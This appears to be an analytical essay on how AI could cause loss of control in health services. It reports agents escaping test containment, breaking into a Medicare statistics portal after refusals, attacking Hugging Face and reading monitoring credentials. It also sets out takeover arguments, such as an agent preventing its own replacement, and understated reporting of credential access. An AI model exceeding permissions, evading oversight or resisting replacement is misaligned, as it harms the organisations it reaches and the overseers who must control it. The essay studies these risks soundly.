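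Some consequences have lasted much longer than the outage. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage* (2024, updated June 2026) reports that medical practices still face financial, administrative and legal effects.

### The attack on Synnovis

Synnovis runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. A criminal group called Qilin attacked it with ransomware on 3 June 2024 and stole patient data. The two worst-hit hospital trusts had to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). Many family doctors could not order blood tests.

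By the sixteenth week, the two trusts were postponing only six appointments and five procedures a week because of the attack, and NHS England described services as near normal. But Synnovis had still not fully restored the systems for blood transfusion, and the health service was still urgently asking for group O donors. Hospitals use more group O blood when they can't quickly match blood to a patient, because most people can safely receive it.

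The counts of harm to patients differ. Local health officials reported five cases of moderate harm and 114 of low harm in November 2024. Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025) reported two severe cases, 11 moderate ones and more than 120 low in January. The Health Service Journal later counted nearly 600 incidents, of which 170 harmed patients, one of them severely. The number of severe cases fell from two to one as the total rose, so the counts must differ in their sources or in how staff classified the cases.

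King's College Hospital also confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Its investigation found that several factors contributed to the death, including a long wait for a blood test result that the attack had delayed (BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*).

Straw and colleagues collected 316 kinds or cases of harm from cyberattacks, 132 from 59 published studies and 184 from Reddit posts. In one study, doctors who had lost their chemotherapy system had to reconstruct doses from memory. In another, ward staff were unlikely to discover an allergy that had been missed when the patient was admitted. The collection shows what can go wrong but not how often, and the researchers could not verify the Reddit posts as they would a medical record.

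The best estimate of how often such failures kill patients comes from a study of American ransomware attacks between 2016 and 2021. Deaths among patients in the affected hospitals rose by 34 to 38 per cent while systems were down. If three patients in a hundred would normally have died, about four died during an attack. The attacks killed an estimated 69 to 76 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. All of this happened without superintelligence, and most of it before AI agents existed.

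### What AI may do in health services in 2026

Most medical AI still prepares work for a person to approve. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* describes the rapid spread of "ambient scribes", programs that listen to a consultation and write the medical note. Many doctors say these reduce paperwork and burnout, while insurers worry that the notes list more diagnoses and so raise bills. Other programs draft replies to patients' messages, which a doctor or nurse should check before sending. In both cases, a person controls what enters the record or reaches the patient only if they read the draft carefully.

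Insurers use AI to help process requests to approve treatment. In January 2026 Medicare began a trial called WISeR in six states, in which technology companies use AI to assess requests for certain treatments. A clinician has to confirm any refusal, but the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, which gives them a reason to refuse.

Utah has gone further, with a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic will eventually renew prescriptions by itself. Patients choose from about 190 medicines, answer questions and pay $4. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) sets out the stages. Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. From then on, the system involves a clinician only when its own rules require it.

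Doctors were still reviewing every one of the AI's prescription renewals in July, according to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, and in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* had said in January that the AI renewed prescriptions without a doctor's involvement. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received between January and September. If only completed renewals count towards the first 250, at most two groups of medicines can have passed that stage.

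Origo also gives some early results. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other cases it wanted more information, such as a laboratory test. The doctors considered that justified 69 per cent of the time and too cautious 31 per cent of the time. For every 1,000 cases, this comes to:

| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
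|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI wanted more information | 193 | 87 |

The doctors therefore agreed with the AI about 85 per cent of the time. Doctronic has claimed 97 per cent, perhaps for a different period or using a different definition of agreement. The 65 cases in the top row matter most for safety, because without a reviewer those prescriptions would have gone to a pharmacy. Not all of them would have caused harm, since doctors often disagree with each other too.

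In March, 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the scheme. The board's chairman, Alan Smith, told reporters that patients' conditions have often changed when he sees them after six months. The scheme's drug list includes blood thinners, which can be dangerous for a patient who has developed a stomach ulcer. Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI office, thinks the system has been too cautious so far, but his office has removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

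Doctronic's system also can't start a new treatment or change a dose, and its list of permitted drugs excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injections. It confirms existing prescriptions in a national pharmacy database. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the system should also need access to the patient's health record. This could help it notice a new ulcer, but any system with wider access can also expose or damage more if it goes wrong.

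A second Utah pilot, by the company Nolla Health, goes beyond renewals. Its AI examines photographs of an adult's face and can write new prescriptions for certain acne creams. Doctors check the prescriptions in the initial stage, but later they may review some only after the patient has received them.

### An agent that exceeds its permission

AI could cause a loss of control in four main ways. An agent might act outside its permissions, people might use AI to attack, an authorised agent might make mistakes that spread, or staff might gradually lose the ability to overrule the AI.

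Loss of control could begin with a harmless instruction. A hospital might ask an agent to clear a backlog of referrals, and the agent might find that it lacks access to some records. If it has learned to finish tasks regardless of obstacles, it could use an account or a software tool that staff never meant it to use. This could happen without the agent seeking power or intending harm. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that AI can break into real systems without being instructed to.

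The damage such an agent did would depend mainly on its access and on how soon staff noticed. The criminals who broke into Change Healthcare had access for nine days before they encrypted anything. An agent that altered one entry a second would alter 777,600 in that time. An agent that can only draft notes for a doctor to sign is much less dangerous, however clever it is, unless it can get around that restriction.

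This route therefore does not need superintelligence, though greater ability could make an agent harder to detect or stop. Richard Armitage, a British family doctor, argues in *Artificial general intelligence* (2025) that a superintelligence would almost certainly disable its own off switch so that nobody could thwart its goals. Nobody has built such a system, and he offers no medical cases to support the claim.

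### People who attack with AI

In the second route, criminals or hostile governments use an AI that does exactly what they want. Armitage suggests that they could alter health records or interfere with the equipment that monitors patients. He is writing about AGI, but attackers with far less capable tools have already stopped hospitals from working. Attacks on American health organisations more than doubled between 2016 and 2021, before today's AI agents existed.

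AI could make cyberattacks on hospitals more frequent by doing work that used to require skilled people. If it doubled both the number of attempts and the share that succeeded, hospitals would suffer four times as many successful attacks. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses, but a fix protects a hospital only after someone installs it, and hospitals can't easily interrupt machines that patients depend on.

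The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows the danger of delays in installing security updates. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, yet the attack infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*. Hospitals had to divert ambulances and cancel operations. Ordinary attackers have succeeded with known weaknesses, and a superintelligent attacker might also find ones that no defender knew about.

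### Mistakes that spread

An agent can also make mistakes while staying within its permissions. Software can make the same mistake in a thousand hospitals on the same morning, which one tired nurse cannot. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, many of them in hospitals. There was no attacker, and the hospitals had chosen CrowdStrike to protect them.

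Mistakes in records are harder to notice than crashed computers. If a scribe program mistranscribes what a patient says and records a penicillin allergy she doesn't have, another program may copy the allergy into a summary, which a doctor may send to another hospital. Correcting the original note would leave the copies unchanged. Suppose a hospital group produces 100,000 AI-written notes a day, one in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and doctors catch 90 per cent of these. Ten serious mistakes would still enter the records every day, or 3,650 a year. A second AI model could check the notes, but it would help less if it tended to make the same mistakes as the first.

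Trials are poor at detecting rare mistakes. If a renewal system made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 prescriptions, the chance that Utah's first 250 reviews would include none is:

0.999^250 = 0.78

Even over all 1,250 reviews, there would be a 29 per cent chance of seeing none. Doctronic says there have been no adverse events so far. Zero events in 600 renewals would be statistically compatible with a rate as high as about one in 200, and the AI had completed fewer than 600 by the end of September. The system may well be safer than a hurried doctor, but there have been too few cases to tell.

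This route does not require superintelligence either. A more intelligent system should make fewer mistakes, but staff who see fewer mistakes may check less carefully, so the remaining ones could spread further.

### When staff can no longer overrule the system

In the fourth route, nobody breaks a rule and the system may work well. Doctors keep the right to overrule it but lose the skill, time or alternatives they would need to do so.

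The best-known evidence on how AI affects doctors' skill comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the video while a doctor examines the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations the centres still did without AI after its introduction with examinations from the three months before. The 19 doctors were all very experienced.

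The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, this share fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) afterwards. The drop of six percentage points had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the drop was real and AI caused it, doctors working without AI would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients in every 1,000 than before.

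The study does not prove that AI caused the drop, because nobody assigned patients at random to the earlier or later period. The doctors were also busier in the later period, when the centres did 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. Since AI usually helps doctors find more adenomas, this suggests that something else had also changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill, so they may have been paying less attention when the AI was off. The study is a good reason to test for skill loss elsewhere, but it can't show how common or lasting that loss is.

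Lack of time could weaken oversight even if doctors kept all their skills. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, imagines AI taking over many routine tasks so that each doctor can manage thousands more patients. A doctor who had to approve 2,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day would have about 14 seconds for each. She could still reject any of them but would not have time to examine most.

A hospital may also be unable to switch its AI off without stopping the service, if it no longer employs people who can book appointments, calculate doses and write referrals themselves. Managers might then keep a faulty system running because stopping the service would be worse. Straw and colleagues cite research showing that intensive care units already often leave dose calculations to computers, which makes medication errors more likely when the computers fail.

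In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to the whole of society. They argue that governments, companies and other institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI can do most of this work, institutions will have less reason to respond to human wishes. Competition puts institutions that keep people in charge at a disadvantage, and as people lose economic influence, they can lose influence over politics and culture too. People could permanently lose control even if no AI planned to take over. In health care, for example, nurses can now press for safer staffing by threatening to strike, but a hospital that hardly needed nurses would have little reason to respond to that threat.

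One objection is that people would keep their votes, property and laws. According to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, some American states are already passing laws to ensure that only humans hold medical licences. But Utah has allowed AI-based prescription renewals, and cheaper care will tempt other states to follow. Another objection is that AI which really served its users would warn them about such a trend and help them resist it. That is possible, but a hospital's AI might serve the hospital's owners rather than its patients.

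People can also depend on a system without losing control of it. Doctors cannot do by hand what a laboratory analyser does, but they control the analysers because they can test them against known samples, notice implausible results and send the blood to another laboratory. Hospitals could likewise control AI if they could check its work independently and had a second system to use instead. This seems the strongest objection, but it applies only to AI that people can check in this way, and the Synnovis attack showed how hard it is to replace even a laboratory at short notice.

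Kulveit and colleagues describe a chain of plausible causes, but there is little evidence yet on how strong each link is. Their full scenario needs AI that can replace people in most kinds of work, which is close to AGI but well short of superintelligence. A single hospital could lose practical control with much weaker AI, if it were reliable enough for managers to stop paying for staff who can do the work without it.

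## What AI agents have already done without permission

AI agents have already exceeded their permissions on real computer systems, including one that belongs to a health service. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The breach did little harm, but the aftermath is unusually well documented because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November.

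### The breach of the Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which gives a timeline from the tabled documents, adds that the agent lacked the safeguards typical of public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a Services Australia portal that researchers typically use. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent tried other ways in, found a security weakness and retrieved both public and non-public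 data.

This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. Many reports give the date as 18 June because it was late morning on 18 June in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days from 18 June to 10 September, when OpenAI told Services Australia about the incident, but this combines a Californian date with an Australian one. The gap is 83 days if both dates are Australian.

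OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, which it began doing after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. Four weeks later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using the agency's address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m., and nobody at the agency noticed it until its security team did its daily check of the inbox the following afternoon.

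| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency | 88 |
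| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national officials for cybersecurity and AI safety learn of the breach | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

(The Guardian reported the notice to the Signals Directorate and the contact on 22 September, as Bot Mutiny relates.)

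Most of the delay was therefore OpenAI's. For up to 54 days the company apparently didn't know what its agent had done, and for at least 29 more it knew but did not tell the agency. It attributed the second period to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Services Australia was also slow, taking 12 days to ask for details after OpenAI's email offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

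Albanese called it unacceptable that OpenAI had sent its report to a public mailbox. An outside researcher who notices a weakness in a government website would reasonably write there. OpenAI's report was more serious because its own model had already used the weakness to get in.

### What officials established and what OpenAI reported

Services Australia's security staff independently confirmed that the weakness existed. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* records that Australian officials also said the agent had reached public and non-public files and had written files to an internal server. They said the portal held aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems that handle individual Medicare claims and personal information. The Greek news site Dnews lists vaccination figures and statistics on subsidised medicines among the portal's contents. It also quotes Stephen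 Duckett, a former head of the health department, as saying that such figures start from individual visits to the doctor but combine the experience of thousands of people.

Much of the rest comes from OpenAI, which had the record of the agent's task and actions. Its review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. This is much more reassuring because the systems were separate and the portal should not have held patient records. Without that separation, a company's review of its own logs would be weak reassurance. Albanese was still cautious when he announced the breach. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

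Australia's Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, said that the Medicare system itself had not been compromised in any way, though some headlines suggested something worse. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) described the target as the country's "health-system database", which readers could easily take to mean medical records.

In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to computer systems. It also said it had found no sign of deleted data or continuing access. By 28 September, when it published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company acknowledged that the agent had accessed some credentials. Credentials can matter more than the files around them because they may open other systems.

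The government, which knew less than OpenAI about what had happened on its own systems, also had to correct its account. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Marles says that the agents' contacts with three other official websites appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. The sites belonged to the Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian Department of Health and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. Days later OpenAI included all three in its apology for unauthorised access, though it said its models had not seen individual medical or crime records, or survey responses that could identify anyone. By the time of a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five government websites.

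The agent got around controls on who may read files and who may change them, two of the four kinds of control that matter in a health service, but only on a statistics site. The change OpenAI described in its email was a small test file. Services Australia could still repair the portal and had begun strengthening its security by 14 September. The breach affected no decisions about patients' care.

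The breach did not take superhuman ability either. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing that it was "not super-sophisticated", and the portal was an old system with light protection. Marles compared the portal's defences to a fence, and those around the government's national security secrets to a fortress. The agent's behaviour is also poor evidence that it wanted power, since it was looking for a figure about skin medicines and OpenAI found no sign that it had arranged to come back.

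### Hugging Face, Anthropic and the British tests

The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was technically much more serious. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack. It ran the test in an environment it believed was isolated and had deliberately reduced some of the safeguards that its public products have, according to Paubox. The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, then identified Hugging Face as a possible source of information about the test.

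Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full administrative control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private collections of code. Inside OpenAI's network, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool the company used. An agent might be able to use such credentials to interfere with the monitoring.

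OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to analyse the attack. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI limited their analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, whereas early commentators had assumed they wanted to steal the answers.

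Other companies have had similar problems. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Containment was the main safeguard that failed in these cases, because Anthropic had misconfigured the tests. Axios reports that Meta also admitted its models had hacked real systems during testing.

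The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied similar behaviour in a complete simulation, so nobody was at risk. It tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests or answers about hacking, switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs the model carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent. These percentages may not apply to the public version, because its filters might stop such attacks. But switching off the filters only removed an obstacle, so it doesn't explain why the model attacked targets it had not been given.

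### Misaligned agents or poor security

In the public debate, some people attribute the agents' actions to misalignment, which usually means that an AI did things its developers had not intended. Others say that companies gave capable software too much freedom and too little supervision, and that the organisations it reached had weak defences.

The Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026) collects Australian academics' views on the Hugging Face attack. Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, objected to the phrase "going rogue" because it suggests that the system had developed its own motive. OpenAI had given the agent a difficult hacking task and removed some of the usual restrictions, so he thought the safeguards were the main failure. David Parry of Murdoch University compared the attack to a robot vacuum cleaner spreading dog mess across the kitchen floor.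 He was more concerned that experienced people had not predicted what would happen when they loosened the restrictions.

Kristen Moore of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, saw a concrete example of the alignment problem. Nobody had told the models to attack another company, but they had worked out that doing so could help them reach their goal. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, thought OpenAI's promise of stronger containment treated only the symptom. He feared that more capable models would learn to cover their tracks. (Noetel also chairs Effective Altruism Australia, part of a movement that has long given priority to risks from AI.)

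Zomaya and Moore largely agree about what happened. An AI can be misaligned without malice or a mind of its own, and Moore also called for secure test environments and close monitoring. They differ more on what most needs fixing. Companies can correct much of the problem with ordinary engineering if the main fault is in the safeguards, but if it is in how the models learn to pursue goals, better containment will help only until an agent finds a gap.

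The Medicare case, which became public two months after these comments, supports the second view more clearly than the Hugging Face attack does. OpenAI had asked the Hugging Face agents to hack, and they went beyond the task's proper limits. The Medicare agent was given an ordinary research question that did not call for a break-in. A human researcher who met the same refusals would probably have asked for access or reported that the figure was unavailable.

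It is still uncertain how clear those refusals were. Albanese described blocks that plainly meant "no". OpenAI described difficulties in obtaining the information, which could also include an error message or a search that found nothing. If the agent mistook a refusal for a technical fault, it was still wrong to break in, but it did not knowingly override a prohibition. The danger to a hospital would be much the same, because many hospital systems refuse access with a short error message and no explanation.

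Poor security helps to explain why the agent succeeded, but not why it tried. A model that stops when a system refuses it access is safe even if that system is poorly secured, and one that doesn't stop can do little outside harm if its developer keeps it off the internet. In June, both of these precautions were missing and the portal's defences were inadequate. A health service can improve only its own defences, since it has no say in how OpenAI trains or confines its models.

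The cases are poor evidence of how common the behaviour is. Information Age reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents in which its agents did things that nobody intended. If there were 100 such incidents in two billion runs, and each involved one run, the rate would be one in 20 million. If each involved 1,000 runs, it would be one in 20,000. Both figures leave out incidents that OpenAI has not found. Most runs may also have given the agent no opportunity to break into anything, so the rate among those that did could be much higher. Even behaviour this rare can affect many organisations when companies run agents at this scale.

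### Who discovers a breach

Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems itself and announced it in mid-July. It recognised that an autonomous agent was responsible but did not know which language model the agent used, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. The public did not know the agents were OpenAI's until the company said so the following week.

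Services Australia did not notice the breach for nearly three months. At the October hearing, Kwon agreed that it might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The agency depended on OpenAI to look through its own old runs, recognise the breach and decide to report it.

A developer may also find a breach and keep it private. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured staff.

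Searching old runs is also expensive. Information Age reported that, the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using its own AI models and about 7,000 dedicated chips. A health agency could not do the same search because the records belong to OpenAI.

### How the company and the government responded

OpenAI apologised to Australians at the end of September. It said it had added network restrictions and monitoring, offered the affected agencies technical help, and promised an Australian task force with independent experts. At the hearing, Kwon said the company's response had not been good enough and it should have told the agencies sooner, even with incomplete information. He also said OpenAI had substantially increased the share of its computing power devoted to alignment, to a "low double-digit percentage". Albanese,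 who had earlier complained to Altman about the delay, welcomed the apology and called the company constructive and open (Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*).

The government set up a taskforce to review how it handles incidents involving AI, and the Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, asked for the portal's data to be moved to the government's newer, better-protected open data site. The move is a sensible precaution against future intrusions by AI agents or people, whatever one thinks about misalignment.

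The government is also considering a law requiring companies to report AI-related security incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome one. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had looked for similar breaches of Australian government systems and found none, and that it would report one within days. If OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August and reported it within three days, Services Australia would still have heard about it 57 days after the break-in, instead of 83. To shorten the first 54 days, OpenAI would have had to notice what its agent was doing much earlier.

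Australian law already prohibits computer intrusion, and the taskforce is considering whether OpenAI broke the law and whether the law suits a world with capable AI agents. Proposals for 2027 include a specialised AI safety body and criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent certain violations, according to Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự*. A company could be liable even if it did not intend the intrusion. Lawmakers would still have to define what counts as carelessness and find a way to enforce the law against developers in other countries.

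## Whether far greater intelligence would be enough to take control

The agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal got past weak defences on an old system, but didn't gain control of anything patients depend on. Some researchers think a far more intelligent AI could use such access to take control of a whole service, or even society, whatever people did to stop it. Others think intelligence is only one of several things an AI would need to do this.

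### The argument from intelligence to control

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a system far more intelligent than people could take control from them, and Yudkowsky and Soares put the argument more starkly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Half of the argument is that a system much better than people at planning would foresee their countermeasures, find flaws in their software that they had missed, and persuade some of them to help it. People would have to guard against actions they could not think of, much as a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the winning move but can be almost certain of losing.

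Whether a system would try to take control also depends on its motives. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being stopped, because it can't achieve the goal once it has stopped. Money, computing power and access are also useful for almost any goal. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to keep waiting times below four weeks, and managers then plan to replace it with a system that the agent expects to do worse. Preventing the replacement would serve the goal, even though nobody asked the agent to do that and it need not fear or hate anyone.

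Luuk breaks the fast version of this argument into steps. Once a superintelligent system exists, it must have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, convert that knowledge into control of something decisive, and use that control to do harm. "Fast" here means between a few minutes and a couple of weeks. If each of these three steps had a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all three would be 12.5 per cent. But a system might have several routes to control. With five independent routes, each with that chance, the probability that at least one would succeed is:

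1 − (1 − 0.125)^5 = 0.49

These numbers are invented, but they show why people who multiply steps and people who count routes reach such different conclusions. The true answer would lie between the two if the routes shared a step. For example, all five routes depend on the system acting harmfully, so all five would fail if it never did.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor object that the argument treats intelligence as power. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, they split intelligence into "capability and power". Capability is what a system can do when given a task, while power is its ability to change the world, which also takes access, resources and authority. They trace human power to tools rather than raw intelligence. For example, a modern surgeon has much the same brain as a Stone Age healer but can do far more with modern tools.

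Luuk also distinguishes intelligence from control, which he defines as the set of actions a system can carry out with its current permissions, tools and physical access. He notes that leaders of ordinary ability have done enormous harm after inheriting an autocratic state, while Archimedes could not have discovered relativity because he lacked two thousand years of later mathematics and measurement. In a hospital, a mediocre program that can change every prescription is more dangerous than a brilliant one with no access to medical systems.

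A superintelligent system might gain power by finding a flaw in the software that restricts it, or by persuading an administrator to remove the restriction. Luuk argues that superintelligence doesn't guarantee success. The system would have to find a suitable flaw, have the means to exploit it, and act before defenders responded, all of which depends on how people have built the particular network. He concedes that if every complex network contained such a flaw, restrictions would eventually fail and alignment would be the only protection left.

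A harder objection to answer is that the system may not need to break in or deceive anyone, because organisations may give it the access themselves. They save more money when an agent can act without asking, and Luuk acknowledges that commercial pressure favours wide permissions and fewer approvals. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan himself expects chief executives to defer to AI on big decisions. He and Kapoor expect people to stay in control because their work will increasingly consist of supervising AI, through methods such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. That may happen, but somebody has to pay for the supervision. We can use the distinction between intelligence and power to decide where to put safeguards, but it doesn't guarantee that organisations will keep them.

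### Physical delays, defenders' AI and motives

Physical action takes time, which is a good reason to doubt that an AI could invent a new weapon or a new kind of factory within days. This delay protects digital records much less. Luuk recognises that an AI could avoid most physical delay if a dangerous system already exists and only a narrow permission barrier protects it, or if everything that matters is digital, so the AI can test its ideas at computer speed.

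Bostrom also thought that a superintelligence could work out a lot from very little evidence, so withholding information from it would be an unreliable safeguard. Luuk replies that even the best theories need testing. His suggestion to "put physics in the loop" is more useful for hospitals. It means requiring a physical key, or a person acting through a separate channel, for the most dangerous actions. Some of this protection already exists, since a false prescription harms nobody until a pharmacist dispenses the drug and someone takes it.

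Defenders would have strong AI too. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried several recent models on a copy of its own systems, all of them found weaknesses worth fixing. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that this makes it vital not to slow down defensive work while adversaries improve their attacks. But hospitals are slow to install fixes, and their AI may be much weaker than the attacker's. If an AI company's newest unreleased model escaped control, it would be more capable than anything a hospital could buy.

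Criminals also get strong models quickly. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to ten months behind the best models in cyber tests in 2025. The gap has since narrowed to four to six months. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, so a hospital has about half a year to prepare after each advance. Defenders who rely on the same model as the attacker may also share its blind spots.

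The last objection is that a very capable system might not seek control at all. Rafizadeh, a political scientist, thinks people project their own evolved drives for status and dominance onto machines. He suggests that the highest intelligence might favour kindness and cooperation, and says the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest. In Persuasion, Kaplan calls it "preposterous" that AI would form its own goals and decide to exterminate humanity.

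Rafizadeh is right that nobody has observed intelligence at that level, but his comparison with kind, clever people is weak. Those people also inherited empathy from evolution, and a machine need not have it. Bostrom's argument doesn't assume any human drive either. He argues that a system resists being stopped because it could not then finish its work.

The strength of an agent's reason to keep itself running depends on its task. An agent that summarises a hundred letters has little to gain from running after it finishes, while one with a permanent instruction to keep waiting times down could always do more by continuing. The intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents show that models sometimes exceed their permissions to complete a task, but they are much weaker evidence that models try to stay in power once the task is over.

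### How well AI persuades people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested one of the disputed steps in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without knowing which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

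AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. None of the human groups came close:

| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

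The last row comes from the second experiment alone, in which AI did slightly better. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, had an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI wrote more than 500 times as fast as the debaters but moved opinions only about one and a half times as far. The people it was talking to still had to read, think and decide at their own speed, so it is hard to see how a system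 a thousand times faster than a person could be a thousand times as persuasive.

More worryingly, people couldn't tell when the partner trying to persuade them was wrong. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the neutral chat, more than three times the 6.6-pence increase from professional canvassers.

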